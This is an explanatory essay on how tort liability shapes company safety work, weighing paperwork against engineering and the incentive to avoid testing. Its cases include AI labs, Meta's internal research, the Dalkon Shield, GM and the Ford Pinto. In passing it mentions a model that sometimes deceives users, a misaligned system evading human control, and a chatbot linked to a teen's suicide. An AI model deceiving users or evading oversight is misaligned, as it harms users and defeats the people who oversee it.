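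Ramakrishnan quotes the legal scholar Brian Fitzpatrick, who says several empirical studies found that reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose. But a company can also use its records to influence the publicity from a lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) opened with OpenAI's statement that the chatbot had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Good records may therefore protect a company's reputation as well as its money. They are less useful when the harm is obvious to everyone, such as when a hospital's AI system fails for a day. Concern for reputation also does little to deter companies when nobody can trace the harm to a particular one.

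The people who run AI labs may also care about safety for its own sake. Leaders who counted each dollar of harm to others as 50 cents of their own loss would make the same choice as leaders facing a $50 million loss of business. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be a mistake to treat AI companies as purely self-interested, but equally unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

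Rewarding people for one task can stop them from doing another that they would have done willingly. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point and will do some work without a bonus. The contractor on a flat fee willingly spends some of his time on the details, but he stops when the owner starts paying for punctuality. An engineer who cares about safety could likewise neglect safety work if her manager began to judge her by how quickly she completed risk forms. Krawiec adds that employees know which policies are for show, which makes those policies even less likely to change what they do.

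Some evidence suggests that liability can strengthen people's concern for others instead of displacing it. In experiments on how legal obligations interact with social norms, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2017) found that liability rules strengthened pro-social behaviour. Their results suggest that strict liability did so more than negligence. Their participants weren't running companies with legal departments, so the experiments are better evidence of how an engineer might react to liability than of how a board would divide a budget.

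### When paperwork and engineering help each other

The substitution argument is weakest where good records make engineering cheaper. Suppose the company has to build a set of tests to produce its record, and its engineers can use those tests to find the fault. The retraining might then cost $100,000 instead of $400,000. It would save $150,000 even after the company had the record, so the company would pay for both the record and the retraining.

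In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, paying for a measured task can help or harm an unmeasured one, depending on whether doing more of the first makes the second easier or harder. For example, paying teachers for test scores damages the teaching of higher-order thinking if teaching basic skills makes it harder to find time for it, but helps if teaching basic skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach. Holmstrom and Milgrom write the effect of one task on the marginal cost of the other as *C₁₂*, which is positive when the second task gets harder and negative when it gets easier. The sign is likely to differ between the records an AI lab keeps. An incident log that engineers search every week probably makes their work easier, while a forty-page approval form for each change probably makes it harder.

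Courts can also make records and engineering more valuable together. Suppose the company's chance of having to pay falls to 30% with a record alone, but to 10% with a record and proof of the real engineering behind it. Counting the remaining expected liability, buying both would then cost the company $950,000, against $1 million for the record alone, so it would narrowly prefer to buy both.

Krawiec proposes a rule for corporate misconduct that would, roughly, give companies credit for showing afterwards that their internal checks had revealed useful information and that they had used it to penalise those responsible. Merely having the checks would earn no credit. An AI lab could similarly get credit for a failed test followed by a repair. But the failed test would also prove that the lab knew about the danger, which could cost it more than the credit is worth if the repair was inadequate.

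### What the argument predicts

If the substitution argument is right, the effect of tort exposure should depend on what courts can check. More exposure should lead to safer designs when an expert can take the product apart, as with a power tool or a fuel tank. In medicine, where the court often has to reconstruct a past decision from the defendant's own notes, more exposure should lead to fuller notes and extra tests, with a smaller fall in injuries. In data security, companies should spend heavily on certificates and legal advice if courts accept these as proof of care, and more on security itself if courts examine how the attacker got in.

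AI companies are likely to respond to lawsuits first with changes that a lawyer can demonstrate to a jury, such as parental controls or a message directing a distressed user to a helpline. Some of these changes will also reduce harm. Lawsuits are likely to do much less to increase research whose benefits are hard to show, even if that research would prevent more harm per dollar.

Raising damages should also affect safety less than giving courts better ways to verify what engineers did. This prediction distinguishes the substitution argument from the simplest deterrence argument, which omits *q* and so treats doubling damages as doubling the reason to take care. If injuries fell sharply after damages rose in a field where defendants could easily improve their records, that would count against the substitution argument.

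Finding that documentation and safety work had grown together would be less informative. Records may have helped the engineers, but a frightening accident could also have led the company to spend more on both. A better study would compare similar companies that faced similar damages, only some of them in courts that gave credit for paperwork. The argument predicts more documentation and more injuries at the companies whose courts gave that credit.

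## Why a company may prefer not to know about a risk

A company can also reduce its expected legal bill through record avoidance, which means testing less and writing less down. In the most extreme case, the company never looks for the risk. Not looking is cheaper than paying consultants for an impressive review, and it may do more damage, because engineers can't fix a fault that nobody has found.

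A bad test result can help a plaintiff prove that the product causes a certain kind of injury. It also shows that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. If the company never ran the test, the plaintiff has to prove causation without it, and may have to pay for the research herself.

### When finding a fault costs more than it saves

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a hidden fault that would cause $50 million of harm. A $200,000 test would reveal the fault, and a repair would cost $2 million. If the developer doesn't test, the victims have a 10% chance of winning compensation. If they can show the court a failed test, their chance rises to 60%. The developer will release the model whether or not it tests.

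| | Expected cost of test and repair | Expected liability | Total cost to the developer | Test, repair and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 0 | $1.0m | $1.0m | $10.0m |
| Test, and repair half the problem | $0.6m | $3.0m | $3.6m | $5.6m |
| Test, and repair all of it | $0.6m | 0 | $0.6m | $0.6m |

The developer gains from testing if the repair removes the fault completely. If the repair only halves the harm, testing is still much better for society, but it costs the developer an extra $2.6 million. The incentive to stay ignorant is therefore strongest for faults that tests can detect but engineers can't fully remove. Some alignment problems are like this. For example, a lab may be able to show that its model sometimes deceives users without knowing how to stop the deception completely.

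The developer would choose to test and make the partial repair only if the victims' chance of winning then fell below 8%, which is lower than their chance if it had never tested. Shavell reached a more general result in 1992. If courts judge a company by the risks it knew about, not by those it should have known about, information can have a negative value to the company. It may then refuse to test, however cheap the test is.

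### Untested chemicals and the Dalkon Shield

The best-known study of this problem, Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), concerns products that cause illness years after exposure. Wagner distinguishes questions that science can't answer, often because experiments on people would be unethical, from questions that nobody has paid to answer. Courts place the burden of both on the victim. Wagner calls the result "immunity for ignorance" combined with a "penalty for knowledge". She reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce.

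Margaret Berger, in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997), likewise explained why a company might reasonably conclude that testing its product and disclosing the results was against its interests. Both scholars wanted to free victims from having to prove causation, so that a company would gain less from ignorance.

Wagner also looked for evidence in data on 43 chemicals. Chemicals with more studies of their effects on human populations tended to have more court opinions about injuries from them, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect. This fits the idea that research leads to lawsuits, but lawsuits can also lead to research, as Wagner notes happened with the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, and an especially harmful chemical might attract both. The correlation is also weak evidence about manufacturers' own decisions to test, because university or research-institute staff wrote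 95% of the human studies whose authors Wagner could trace. Wagner accepts that nobody can prove that tort rules cause manufacturers to avoid learning about hazards, and also blames weak regulation and a market that doesn't reward safety research.

In the early 1970s the A.H. Robins Company sold the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the uterus. Its staff warned in memos that the company lacked adequate animal data on long-term safety and hadn't formally tested the stability of the device's string. Robins began a study on baboons eight months after sales started. One animal in a group of eight died and three in a group of ten suffered a perforated uterus, but Robins never gave the results to the medical profession. A lawyer for the victims later said that the defence had kept company officials away from evidence its lawyers had gathered, so that the officials could testify that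 they had no evidence the Shield was worse than similar devices.

This didn't protect Robins. A California appeals court noted "substantial evidence of a conscious decision" not to test the device. In 1987 the Kansas Supreme Court upheld punitive damages, citing evidence that Robins had dropped or concealed unfavourable studies and burned hundreds of documents. By then the Shield had caused an estimated tens of thousands of serious injuries. The memos show that Robins sold a device it knew it hadn't tested properly, but not that fear of lawsuits was why it hadn't, since testing also costs money and can hurt sales.

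Ignorance is a better defence when outsiders can't easily discover the harm. When toxic shock syndrome spread among American women in 1980, tampon manufacturers gave the government's Center for Disease Control almost no safety research. The agency ran its own studies and soon identified the cause, a bacterium that thrived with tampon use. Wagner therefore limits the argument mainly to delayed harms that have many possible causes. Like an untested chemical, an AI system that slightly worsens thousands of people's medical decisions could cause harm that is hard to trace, whereas a chatbot that encourages a suicide leaves a transcript that the family can read.

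### Why this may matter more for AI

Ramakrishnan thinks companies avoid looking for risks largely because bad results hurt their reputation and attract scrutiny, and that the prospect of lawsuits adds to this. In many other dangerous industries, regulators can require tests, investigate accidents or order recalls, which partly offsets the incentive to stay ignorant. He is especially worried about AI because he says it has no comparable regime, although he notes that recent laws in California and New York require frontier developers to adopt protocols against some catastrophic risks.

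His other reason is that society depends on AI developers to discover the dangers of their own products. Developers employ many of the leading experts and control the most advanced models. Outside researchers can test a public chatbot, but they usually can't examine a model that a company uses only internally. Some of the worst risks, such as a misaligned system evading human control or a model helping someone make a biological weapon, are still poorly understood. Ramakrishnan considers it plausible that learning more about such risks is the most urgent task in governing frontier AI, and he finds it "quite disturbing" that tort law can be expected to hinder that work.

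Ramakrishnan bases his prediction on incentives and doesn't measure whether any AI company has reduced its testing. Labs need tests to build products that work, so they will discover some dangers whatever their lawyers advise. But they can more easily cancel a study that has no commercial use and could produce only bad news.

The same incentive can affect how a company releases a model. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and log how customers use it, or publish the weights so that anyone can run a copy. Ramakrishnan notes that open weights carry a greater risk of misuse, but if a criminal uses them in a cyberattack, the victims will often struggle to prove which model was involved.

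Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model kept on a company's servers has a 1% chance of enabling a $100 million attack, and that victims could trace such an attack to the model 80% of the time. If the company had to pay for every attack traced to its model, its expected bill would be $800,000. Now suppose that publishing the weights doubles the risk to 2% but cuts the chance of tracing the attack to 10%. The expected bill falls to $200,000, although the expected harm doubles from $1 million to $2 million. Under negligence, the company would also risk a jury blaming it for choosing the riskier release without a good reason. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability provides no such deterrent. The example leaves out the benefits of open weights to other researchers and businesses, which could be a good reason for the release.

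### The legal dangers of not testing

A company that has done no testing may have little to say in its defence. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had answered a lawsuit over a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. In each case he reviewed, the developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in the Raine case. He adds that a developer that admitted releasing a dangerous model whose risk it couldn't reduce would be inviting punitive damages.

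Wagner is less confident that diligence will protect a company. Some states protect a manufacturer whose research matched the best scientific knowledge of its time, but others don't, and plaintiffs often have some choice over where to sue. The standard is also vague. If a jury decides that the testing fell slightly short, the company loses its protection and the plaintiff can use the bad test results against it.

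Failing to test can also count against a company, but usually only as part of another claim. Bexis (2007), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, lists decisions from Iowa, Texas, California and elsewhere that rejected an independent duty to test. In a Pennsylvania ruling quoted by Bexis (2010), the court treated any such duty as part of a design defect claim, so the plaintiff has to show what was wrong with the product, not just that a test was missing. In a negligence case, the company may still be responsible for what it should have known. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" (what it knew or what a reasonable company would have found out) that nobody should use it.

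Jurors may punish ignorance more severely than the formal rules suggest. Berger thought this explained many of the verdicts against Merrell, the maker of Bendectin. The scientific evidence that the drug caused birth defects was weak, but Merrell had failed to test it properly, and jurors' anger about that seems to have influenced their view of causation. If so, a company can lose a lawsuit because it didn't test its product, even when the product is harmless. An AI company faces a similar danger if its competitors publish the results of a test it never ran.

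Jacob and Shapira take a more optimistic view of lawsuits in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*. They argue that negligence suits produce information that the public would otherwise lack. To prove negligence, the plaintiff has to investigate whether the defendant could have avoided the harm and how its conduct compared with that of others in the industry. Customers, employees and regulators can then use the findings. Under strict liability, the case may reveal only that the defendant's activity caused an injury. Jacob and Shapira use this difference to explain why some doctors' organisations lobbied for strict liability in the 1990s, even though it would have made it easier for patients to win. In their account, the doctors were more afraid of harm to their reputations than of damages that their insurers would pay.

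Jacob and Shapira acknowledge that the public ignores many lawsuits, that courts make mistakes, and that fear for their reputations can lead defendants to behave worse. For AI, the greater difficulty is that discovery reveals only what a company knows or has recorded. It could show that a lab hid a danger it had found or skipped an obvious test, but it can't reveal the result of a test that nobody ran. Negligence suits could therefore inform the public about current models while discouraging labs from learning more about future ones.

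### Protecting repairs and self-criticism

In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 is meant to stop companies from worrying that a repair will be treated as an admission of fault. Under the rule, a plaintiff can't use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. If a chatbot harms a user and the company then retrains it, the user can't present the retraining as proof that the old version was defective. But the user may present it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was possible if the company denies it.

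The rule protects repairs better than it protects investigations. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of a stress test that the manufacturer had run after a crash, because the test wasn't a repair. The rule also applies only to measures taken after the injury in the case. If a lab fixes a fault and an old version still in use later hurts someone else, that person can use the fix as evidence.

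Many suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts, which have their own version of the rule. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that this version doesn't apply to strict products liability. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass manufacturer would leave a product unimproved, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of the improvement out of one. That reasoning applies to a company that already knows what is wrong, and is less reassuring about one that is still deciding whether to find out.

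A privilege for self-critical analysis would let a company keep candid reviews of its own failures out of discovery. A federal trial court accepted the idea in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), when it refused to give a plaintiff the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff had reviewed patient care. Other courts have mostly been reluctant to extend it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court declined to protect routine pre-accident safety reviews, partly because companies already have good reasons to conduct them, including avoiding lawsuits. Without a reliable privilege, a company can ask its lawyers to run the investigation and claim the ordinary legal privilege, as many do after a data breach.

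Even with a perfect privilege, a developer might choose not to test. If the developer in the worked example could hide the failed test, the victims' chance of winning would stay at 10%. Testing and making the partial repair would then cost the developer $1.1 million, compared with $1 million for not testing. The privilege would remove the penalty for knowledge, but the developer would still have little reason to prevent harm that it probably wouldn't have to pay for. The privilege would also protect a company that found a fault and did nothing about it.

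### Meta's research as evidence against it

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, hired social scientists more than a decade ago to study how its services affected users. *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) describes this as a way for Meta to show that it took the risks seriously. In 2026, plaintiffs used the research against the company.

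On 24 March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. The next day a California jury ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million over platform designs that harmed young people, according to PPC Land's *Meta's PR response to child harm verdicts draws scrutiny*. The state brought the New Mexico case under consumer-protection law, so the $375 million isn't an ordinary tort award. Meta has appealed against the California verdict.

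Internet companies often escape such cases before discovery by invoking Section 230, a federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. Here the courts let claims about design and consumer protection proceed, and Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) concludes that "discovery is where the cases were won." The evidence included a July 2020 report called *Child Safety State of Play*, which listed weaknesses in Instagram such as the difficulty of reporting disappearing videos. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*, other documents described a policy under which people could report an account 16 times for predatory behaviour before Meta banned it.

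Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, told Vanian that the internal findings seemed to contradict how Meta portrayed itself in public. If that contradiction persuaded the jurors, Meta could have reduced its legal risk by fixing more of the problems or describing them honestly. But cancelling the research might have been cheaper and would have left the plaintiffs with less evidence.

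There is much less evidence that companies have cut research because of these cases. Tech Defused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that some technology companies have cut internal safety research teams and restricted outside academics' access. It describes these changes as part of a broader industry shift and doesn't show that lawsuits caused them. Boland's remark that Meta's researchers seem to have lost their former freedom is a former executive's impression. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* warns that companies may become less willing to study harm if the studies become legal liabilities, but this is a prediction.

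Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, gave more direct testimony before the verdicts. In September 2025 they told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had restricted and suppressed research on harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. If their account is accurate, legal concerns changed what the company's researchers could study and record, though publicity and regulation may have worried the lawyers as much as tort suits did. The whistleblower Frances Haugen had already embarrassed Meta in 2021 by leaking internal research. In a Tennessee trial in August 2026, a senior Meta data analyst cited a famous leak as a reason not to publish user research, saying that people would misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. A company could keep its research private for that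 reason without doing any less of it.

The verdicts may also have encouraged safety work. Two days after the California decision, Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) reported that companies were refocusing their products on children's safety, especially through features such as age verification. It was too early to tell whether those plans would make products safer. Age checks are easy to show to a jury, so a company could add them while cutting research into harms it didn't yet understand.

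## Product safety: did liability change designs or warnings?

Manufacturers of cars, drugs, machine tools and aircraft have far more experience with products liability than AI companies. American courts expanded it quickly from the 1960s, so researchers have had decades to study how companies responded. If the substitution argument is right, liability should encourage engineering comparatively more in these industries, because experts can inspect the products.

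### What designers learned from lawsuits

In *Designing safer products*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Eads and Reuter (1983) interviewed product-safety officials at major manufacturers. They concluded that liability influenced design more than other outside pressures did, but that its message to designers was vague. Designers knew that someone would sue if they weren't careful, but not how to be careful or how careful to be.

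A jury reaches its verdict years after the designers finished their work, gives no reasons, and may contradict an earlier verdict on a similar machine. By contrast, the federal standard for fuel tanks specifies the speed of a test crash and how much fuel may leak. A company under strong but vague pressure may improve its designs, but it may also add labels and sign-offs because it can't tell what the next jury will care about. Interviews can't show whether the design changes or the paperwork did more to prevent injuries, and safety officials had some reason to stress the threat of liability, since it justified their own jobs.

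*Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices* (Garber, 1993) drew on interviews at three large pharmaceutical companies, along with simulations and other data. It found that liability encouraged companies to invest in safer medical device designs, but also led them to withdraw products that doctors generally considered beneficial. In *Product Liability, Punitive Damages, Business Decisions and Economic Outcomes* (1998), Garber called the liability system "haphazard as a deterrence mechanism" and argued that its effects differ substantially between industries.

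### Research spending and new devices

Redesigning a product takes research, so research budgets are a rough measure of whether companies tried to do it. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied American manufacturers in the early 1980s. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research intensity, the share of sales revenue spent on research and development, by 15%. At very high levels, liability reduced it. One plausible reason is that a company can lower moderate liability costs by improving its product, but is better off leaving the market if those costs exceed any likely profit.

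The effect was stronger for research into products than for research into manufacturing processes, which is consistent with courts' growing attention to defective designs at the time. But research spending can go toward faster engines as well as safer brakes, so higher spending needn't mean safer products. Companies that keep launching unfamiliar products may also attract more lawsuits and spend more on research without the lawsuits causing the spending.

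Many states cap the damages that a malpractice victim can win for pain and suffering. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2017) found that laws limiting health-care providers' liability were associated with significantly fewer medical device patents. In an earlier version, they estimated a fall of roughly 14% for caps on pain-and-suffering damages. The likely explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy new technology to protect themselves, so a cap that reduces their fear also reduces demand for new devices. The fall was largest in the medical fields where malpractice claims were most likely.

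This suggests that liability can affect a manufacturer through its customers. A hospital that might have to pay for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to demand a better system. But a doctor might also buy a device because it produces a reassuring record, and a count of patents can't distinguish that device from one that prevents injuries. The caps also had no apparent effect on the number of highest-quality patents.

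Liability can also stop useful products from reaching anyone. Around 1990, after a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in them. This gave other suppliers of polymers for implants reason to fear similar suits. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared the change in implant innovation after this increase in risk with the change in technologies it didn't affect. They found that implant innovation fell sharply, but polymer patenting didn't change significantly. A supplier that earned little from implants could cut its tort exposure simply by refusing to sell to implant makers, without doing any safety work.

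Galasso and Luo's newest study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), is more encouraging. They found that lawsuits over medical devices led to fewer new products in the affected device category but not in others, and that companies didn't slow their patenting. Litigation also appeared to lead companies to develop safer devices. To check that the lawsuits were responsible, Galasso and Luo used two rule changes that altered how likely companies were to be sued. One changed what information about injuries and malfunctions was public, and the other changed when federal law overrides state law. This is some of the best evidence that liability changes designs, though it comes from an industry in which a regulator also reviews many products before sale.

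### Why fewer small planes crashed after manufacturers stopped being liable

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 exempted makers of small aircraft from product liability claims once a plane reached 18 years of age. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the age limit to estimate the exemption's effect and found that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, whereas one might expect it to rise if liability makes products safer.

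Tabarrok explains in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them. Removing their liability could therefore affect only what owners and pilots did. The law made owners of old planes bear more of the cost of a crash, part of which they could previously hope to recover from the manufacturer.

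Suppose a crash would cost an owner $1 million, and the owner expects to recover 40% of that from the manufacturer (these numbers are invented). A yearly precaution costs $3,000 and reduces the chance of a crash by 0.4 percentage points. It saves the owner 0.4% of the remaining $600,000, or $2,400, which is less than it costs. If the owner had no claim against the manufacturer, the precaution would save $4,000 and be worth buying. Economists call this weaker incentive to take precautions moral hazard.

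The financial incentive to avoid crashes mostly led to modest changes in how much and how people flew. *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (Mother Jones, 2013) quotes Tabarrok's summary that owners and pilots retired older aircraft, flew less at night, and took precautions such as filing flight plans. Part of the fall in accidents therefore came from less flying, which is a loss for people who wanted to fly.

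The study shows that users respond to liability too, and that protecting them from losses can make them less careful. It provides little evidence on whether liability improves new designs, because manufacturers remained liable for a plane's first 18 years.

Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by raising the price of new planes, which led people to keep flying old ones. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, reported that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They concluded that this cut sales of new planes by 90%, and that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also boosted sales of homebuilt planes, which crash more often. But there was a deep recession in the early 1980s, and interest rates were high, so it is hard to know how much of the fall in sales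 lawsuits caused.

### Lawsuits as a source of recalls

A recall improves safety if the repair works, because it fixes products that people already own. *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) examined car recalls that followed lawsuits, including those for General Motors ignition switches and Takata airbags. Plaintiffs' lawyers uncovered some defects that the regulator, or even the manufacturer, did not know about. According to a summary by an advocacy group, the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Litigation’s Safety Role* (2019), recalls that followed litigation were on average four times larger than others, and most involved more dangerous defects.

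The comparison doesn't show that lawsuits made recalls larger. A dangerous defect in millions of cars would injure many people, attract many lawyers and lead to a large recall even if the lawsuits had no effect. The individual cases are better evidence because they can show which facts came out in a lawsuit before the regulator acted.

GM's ignition switch shows how slow this process can be. The switch could slip out of position during driving, cutting engine power and possibly disabling the airbags. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, reports that in 2005 a GM engineering manager put the cost of changing the switch at 90 cents per vehicle, plus $400,000 for machinery. In 2007 GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. It didn't begin one until 2014. The company attributed 13 deaths to the defect, but by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation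 scheme had accepted 50 death claims. Lawsuits may have helped bring about the recall, but for years the prospect of them wasn't enough to make GM fix the cars.

Recalls can also help a company in court. In *The Intersection Between Product Compliance and Product Liability*, practising lawyers Lorimer, Howard and Wolfe (2025) warn that a recall publicly acknowledges a possible danger and may attract lawsuits. But they say a prompt, well-managed recall may be an effective defence to a proposed class action, in which one suit covers many customers. This defence depends partly on giving customers a remedy, such as a free repair, so the same measure can protect both the company and its customers.

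### Would companies have improved safety anyway?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that liability adds little benefit for many widely sold products. A company whose products hurt people loses sales, and it often has to meet safety regulations as well. If these pressures have already led it to take the worthwhile precautions, there are none left for the threat of a lawsuit to prompt. Polinsky and Shavell looked at research on several widely sold products and found no good evidence that liability had made those products significantly safer.

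Victims also often receive money from their own insurers, so liability compensates them less than it seems to. Each dollar that a victim receives from a manufacturer costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. Polinsky and Shavell therefore think society often pays a high price for a small improvement in safety.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that the evidence fell far short of proving this, and that Polinsky and Shavell had ignored other benefits of letting injured people sue. They called the case for some form of products liability "really quite easy." Polinsky and Shavell replied by restating their claim as one about many products, especially widely sold ones, which leaves room for liability for other products.

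The two sides disagree partly about how to interpret a lack of evidence. American liability law expanded while regulators were issuing new standards and customers were becoming more interested in safety, and no comparable country made the same cars without lawsuits. A study could therefore easily miss a real effect of liability, though that doesn't prove there was one. Lawsuits can also work through customers and regulators. If a lawsuit reveals a defect, customers may avoid the product and the regulator may order a recall. A study that credits the resulting improvement to the market or the regulator would understate the lawsuit's effect.

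By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, liability is more attractive for frontier AI than for cars, since they accept that it may be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak. Market forces are especially weak when the victim isn't a customer, but a company already has a good reason to reduce chatbot mistakes that annoy paying users.

### Warnings as cheap protection

Manufacturers can respond to a dangerous saw by adding a guard or a warning label. A guard takes design work and new tooling and may make the saw less convenient to use, while a label costs a few cents. With a label, the company can also rebut a claim that it failed to warn, and argue that the user ignored clear instructions. The American Law Institute's 1965 summary of tort law made labels even more valuable by stating that a seller who gave an adequate warning could assume users would read and follow it.

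Longer warnings add to a company's printing costs, but they also take up users' time and attention. A federal appeals court recognised this in *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988). A worker burned in a propane fire argued that the label on the gas cylinders should have said more. The court refused to require a longer list, reasoning that each extra warning weakens the others. In *Hood v. Ryobi* (1999), another federal appeals court rejected a similar claim by a man who had removed the guards from his saw despite repeated warnings. He argued that the company should have told him the blade might fly off. Both courts saw that rewarding ever more detailed warnings could make people less safe.

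In 2011, Jon Duke and two colleagues published an analysis of more than 5,600 American drug labels, which listed an average of 70 possible side effects each and as many as 525. A doctor looking for the few serious risks could easily miss them. But a regulator approves these labels, and larger drug trials reveal more side effects, so the length of the labels doesn't prove that liability is the cause. There is much less evidence on how many extra injuries over-warning causes.

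Some warnings prevent injuries. In 1997, Eli Cox and three colleagues combined the results of earlier experiments and found that product warnings increased safe behaviour on average. This is evidence against dismissing warnings as defensive documentation. Warnings become a problem when a company adds one instead of making a design change that would have protected people who don't read labels.

Courts can refuse to accept a warning as a substitute for a safer design. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a man tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a slightly larger wheel, despite a label with a picture warning of the danger. The tyre exploded and injured him. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld a verdict against the manufacturer, because a safer design for the tyre's edge was available and competitors already used it. In its revised summary of products liability, published that year,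 the American Law Institute had likewise adopted the principle that a company can't rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of a danger in place if it can reasonably design the danger out.

A notice that a chatbot makes mistakes is much like the label on the saw. Under the Martinez approach, the company would still have to explain why it hadn't adopted a feasible change that would have made the mistakes rarer. How well the notice protects the company therefore depends on whether the plaintiff can identify such a change.

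### The Ford Pinto and the danger of doing the sums

Ford's Pinto was a small, cheap car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. In 1972 such a fire killed the driver of one Pinto and badly burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. According to Quimbee's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, crash tests had shown that an impact at 20 miles per hour would damage the tank, and several fairly cheap changes could have fixed the problem. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million.

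In the popular account, Ford calculated that paying for burned customers would cost less than fixing the Pinto. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) made the accusation famous. The magazine also published the figures from a Ford memo in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles × $11 | about $137m |
| Benefit of the change | 180 deaths × $200,000, 180 serious burns × $67,000 and 2,100 vehicles × $700 | about $49.5m |

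Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to a summary of his findings in WardsAuto, a trade magazine, Ford wrote the memo for federal regulators. It covered American cars in general and concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end crashes. It didn't compare the cost of a repair with the cost of lawsuits. Ford produced the memo in 1973, after Grimshaw's accident, so it can't have guided the design of the car.

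The Pinto's fuel tank was also in the same position as in over 90% of American cars, as the law professor Richard Epstein pointed out in 1980. Daily Journal's *Road Kill* (2000) attributes 27 deaths to the design flaw, far fewer than the hundreds that early reports claimed. These facts don't show that the tank was acceptable, because cheap improvements were available.

Accounts differ on whether the memo played any part in the Grimshaw trial, but other juries punished companies for similar calculations. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Stubblefield* (1984), a Georgia appeals court upheld $8 million in punitive damages over a death in another Ford. The court quoted an internal memo that recommended delaying safety measures until 1976 to save $20.9 million. In 1999 a California jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against GM after a fuel-tank fire burned six people. The judge later cut the award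 to about $1.1 billion. A GM engineer had calculated in 1973 that preventing all such fires was worth $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said moving the tank would have cost $8.59.

Viscusi thinks both companies did the calculation badly, because they valued a life at about $200,000. The usual measure, based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, was $7 million around the time of the trial. At that value, moving GM's tank was easily worth the cost. A better calculation might have produced a safer car, though it might not have helped GM in court.

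In two experiments, Viscusi gave almost 700 people eligible for jury service an account of a fatal car fault and asked whether they would award punitive damages. In every version below, fixing the fault would have cost $4 million per life saved.

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1m |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the compensation paid | About the same | $3.5m |
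| Analysis valuing a life at $3m, as the regulator did | No lower | $10m |
| Analysis that the company then ignored | 89% | $3m |
| Analysis explained as part of a wider effort that had improved other features | 76% | $1m |

Mock jurors awarded more when the company had valued lives more highly, perhaps because they felt that a penalty had to exceed the company's own figure. Only a company that explained how its analyses had made other parts of the car safer did slightly better than one that had done no analysis. Real jurors hear from both sides and argue with each other, so these dollar amounts are a poor guide to actual verdicts. But the experiments suggest that a company can't protect itself just by using the right numbers. Jurors seem to dislike companies that write down the very comparison Hand's formula calls for, which is awkward for negligence law.

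GM later discouraged its staff from writing frankly about safety. A company memo listed words to avoid in reports, including "defect", "dangerous", "safety" and "deathtrap". Viscusi suspects that GM's experience in court contributed to this, but acknowledges that nobody has established the connection. He would bar plaintiffs from using a company's risk analysis if it follows the government's methods, unless the company rejected a change that the analysis had found worthwhile.

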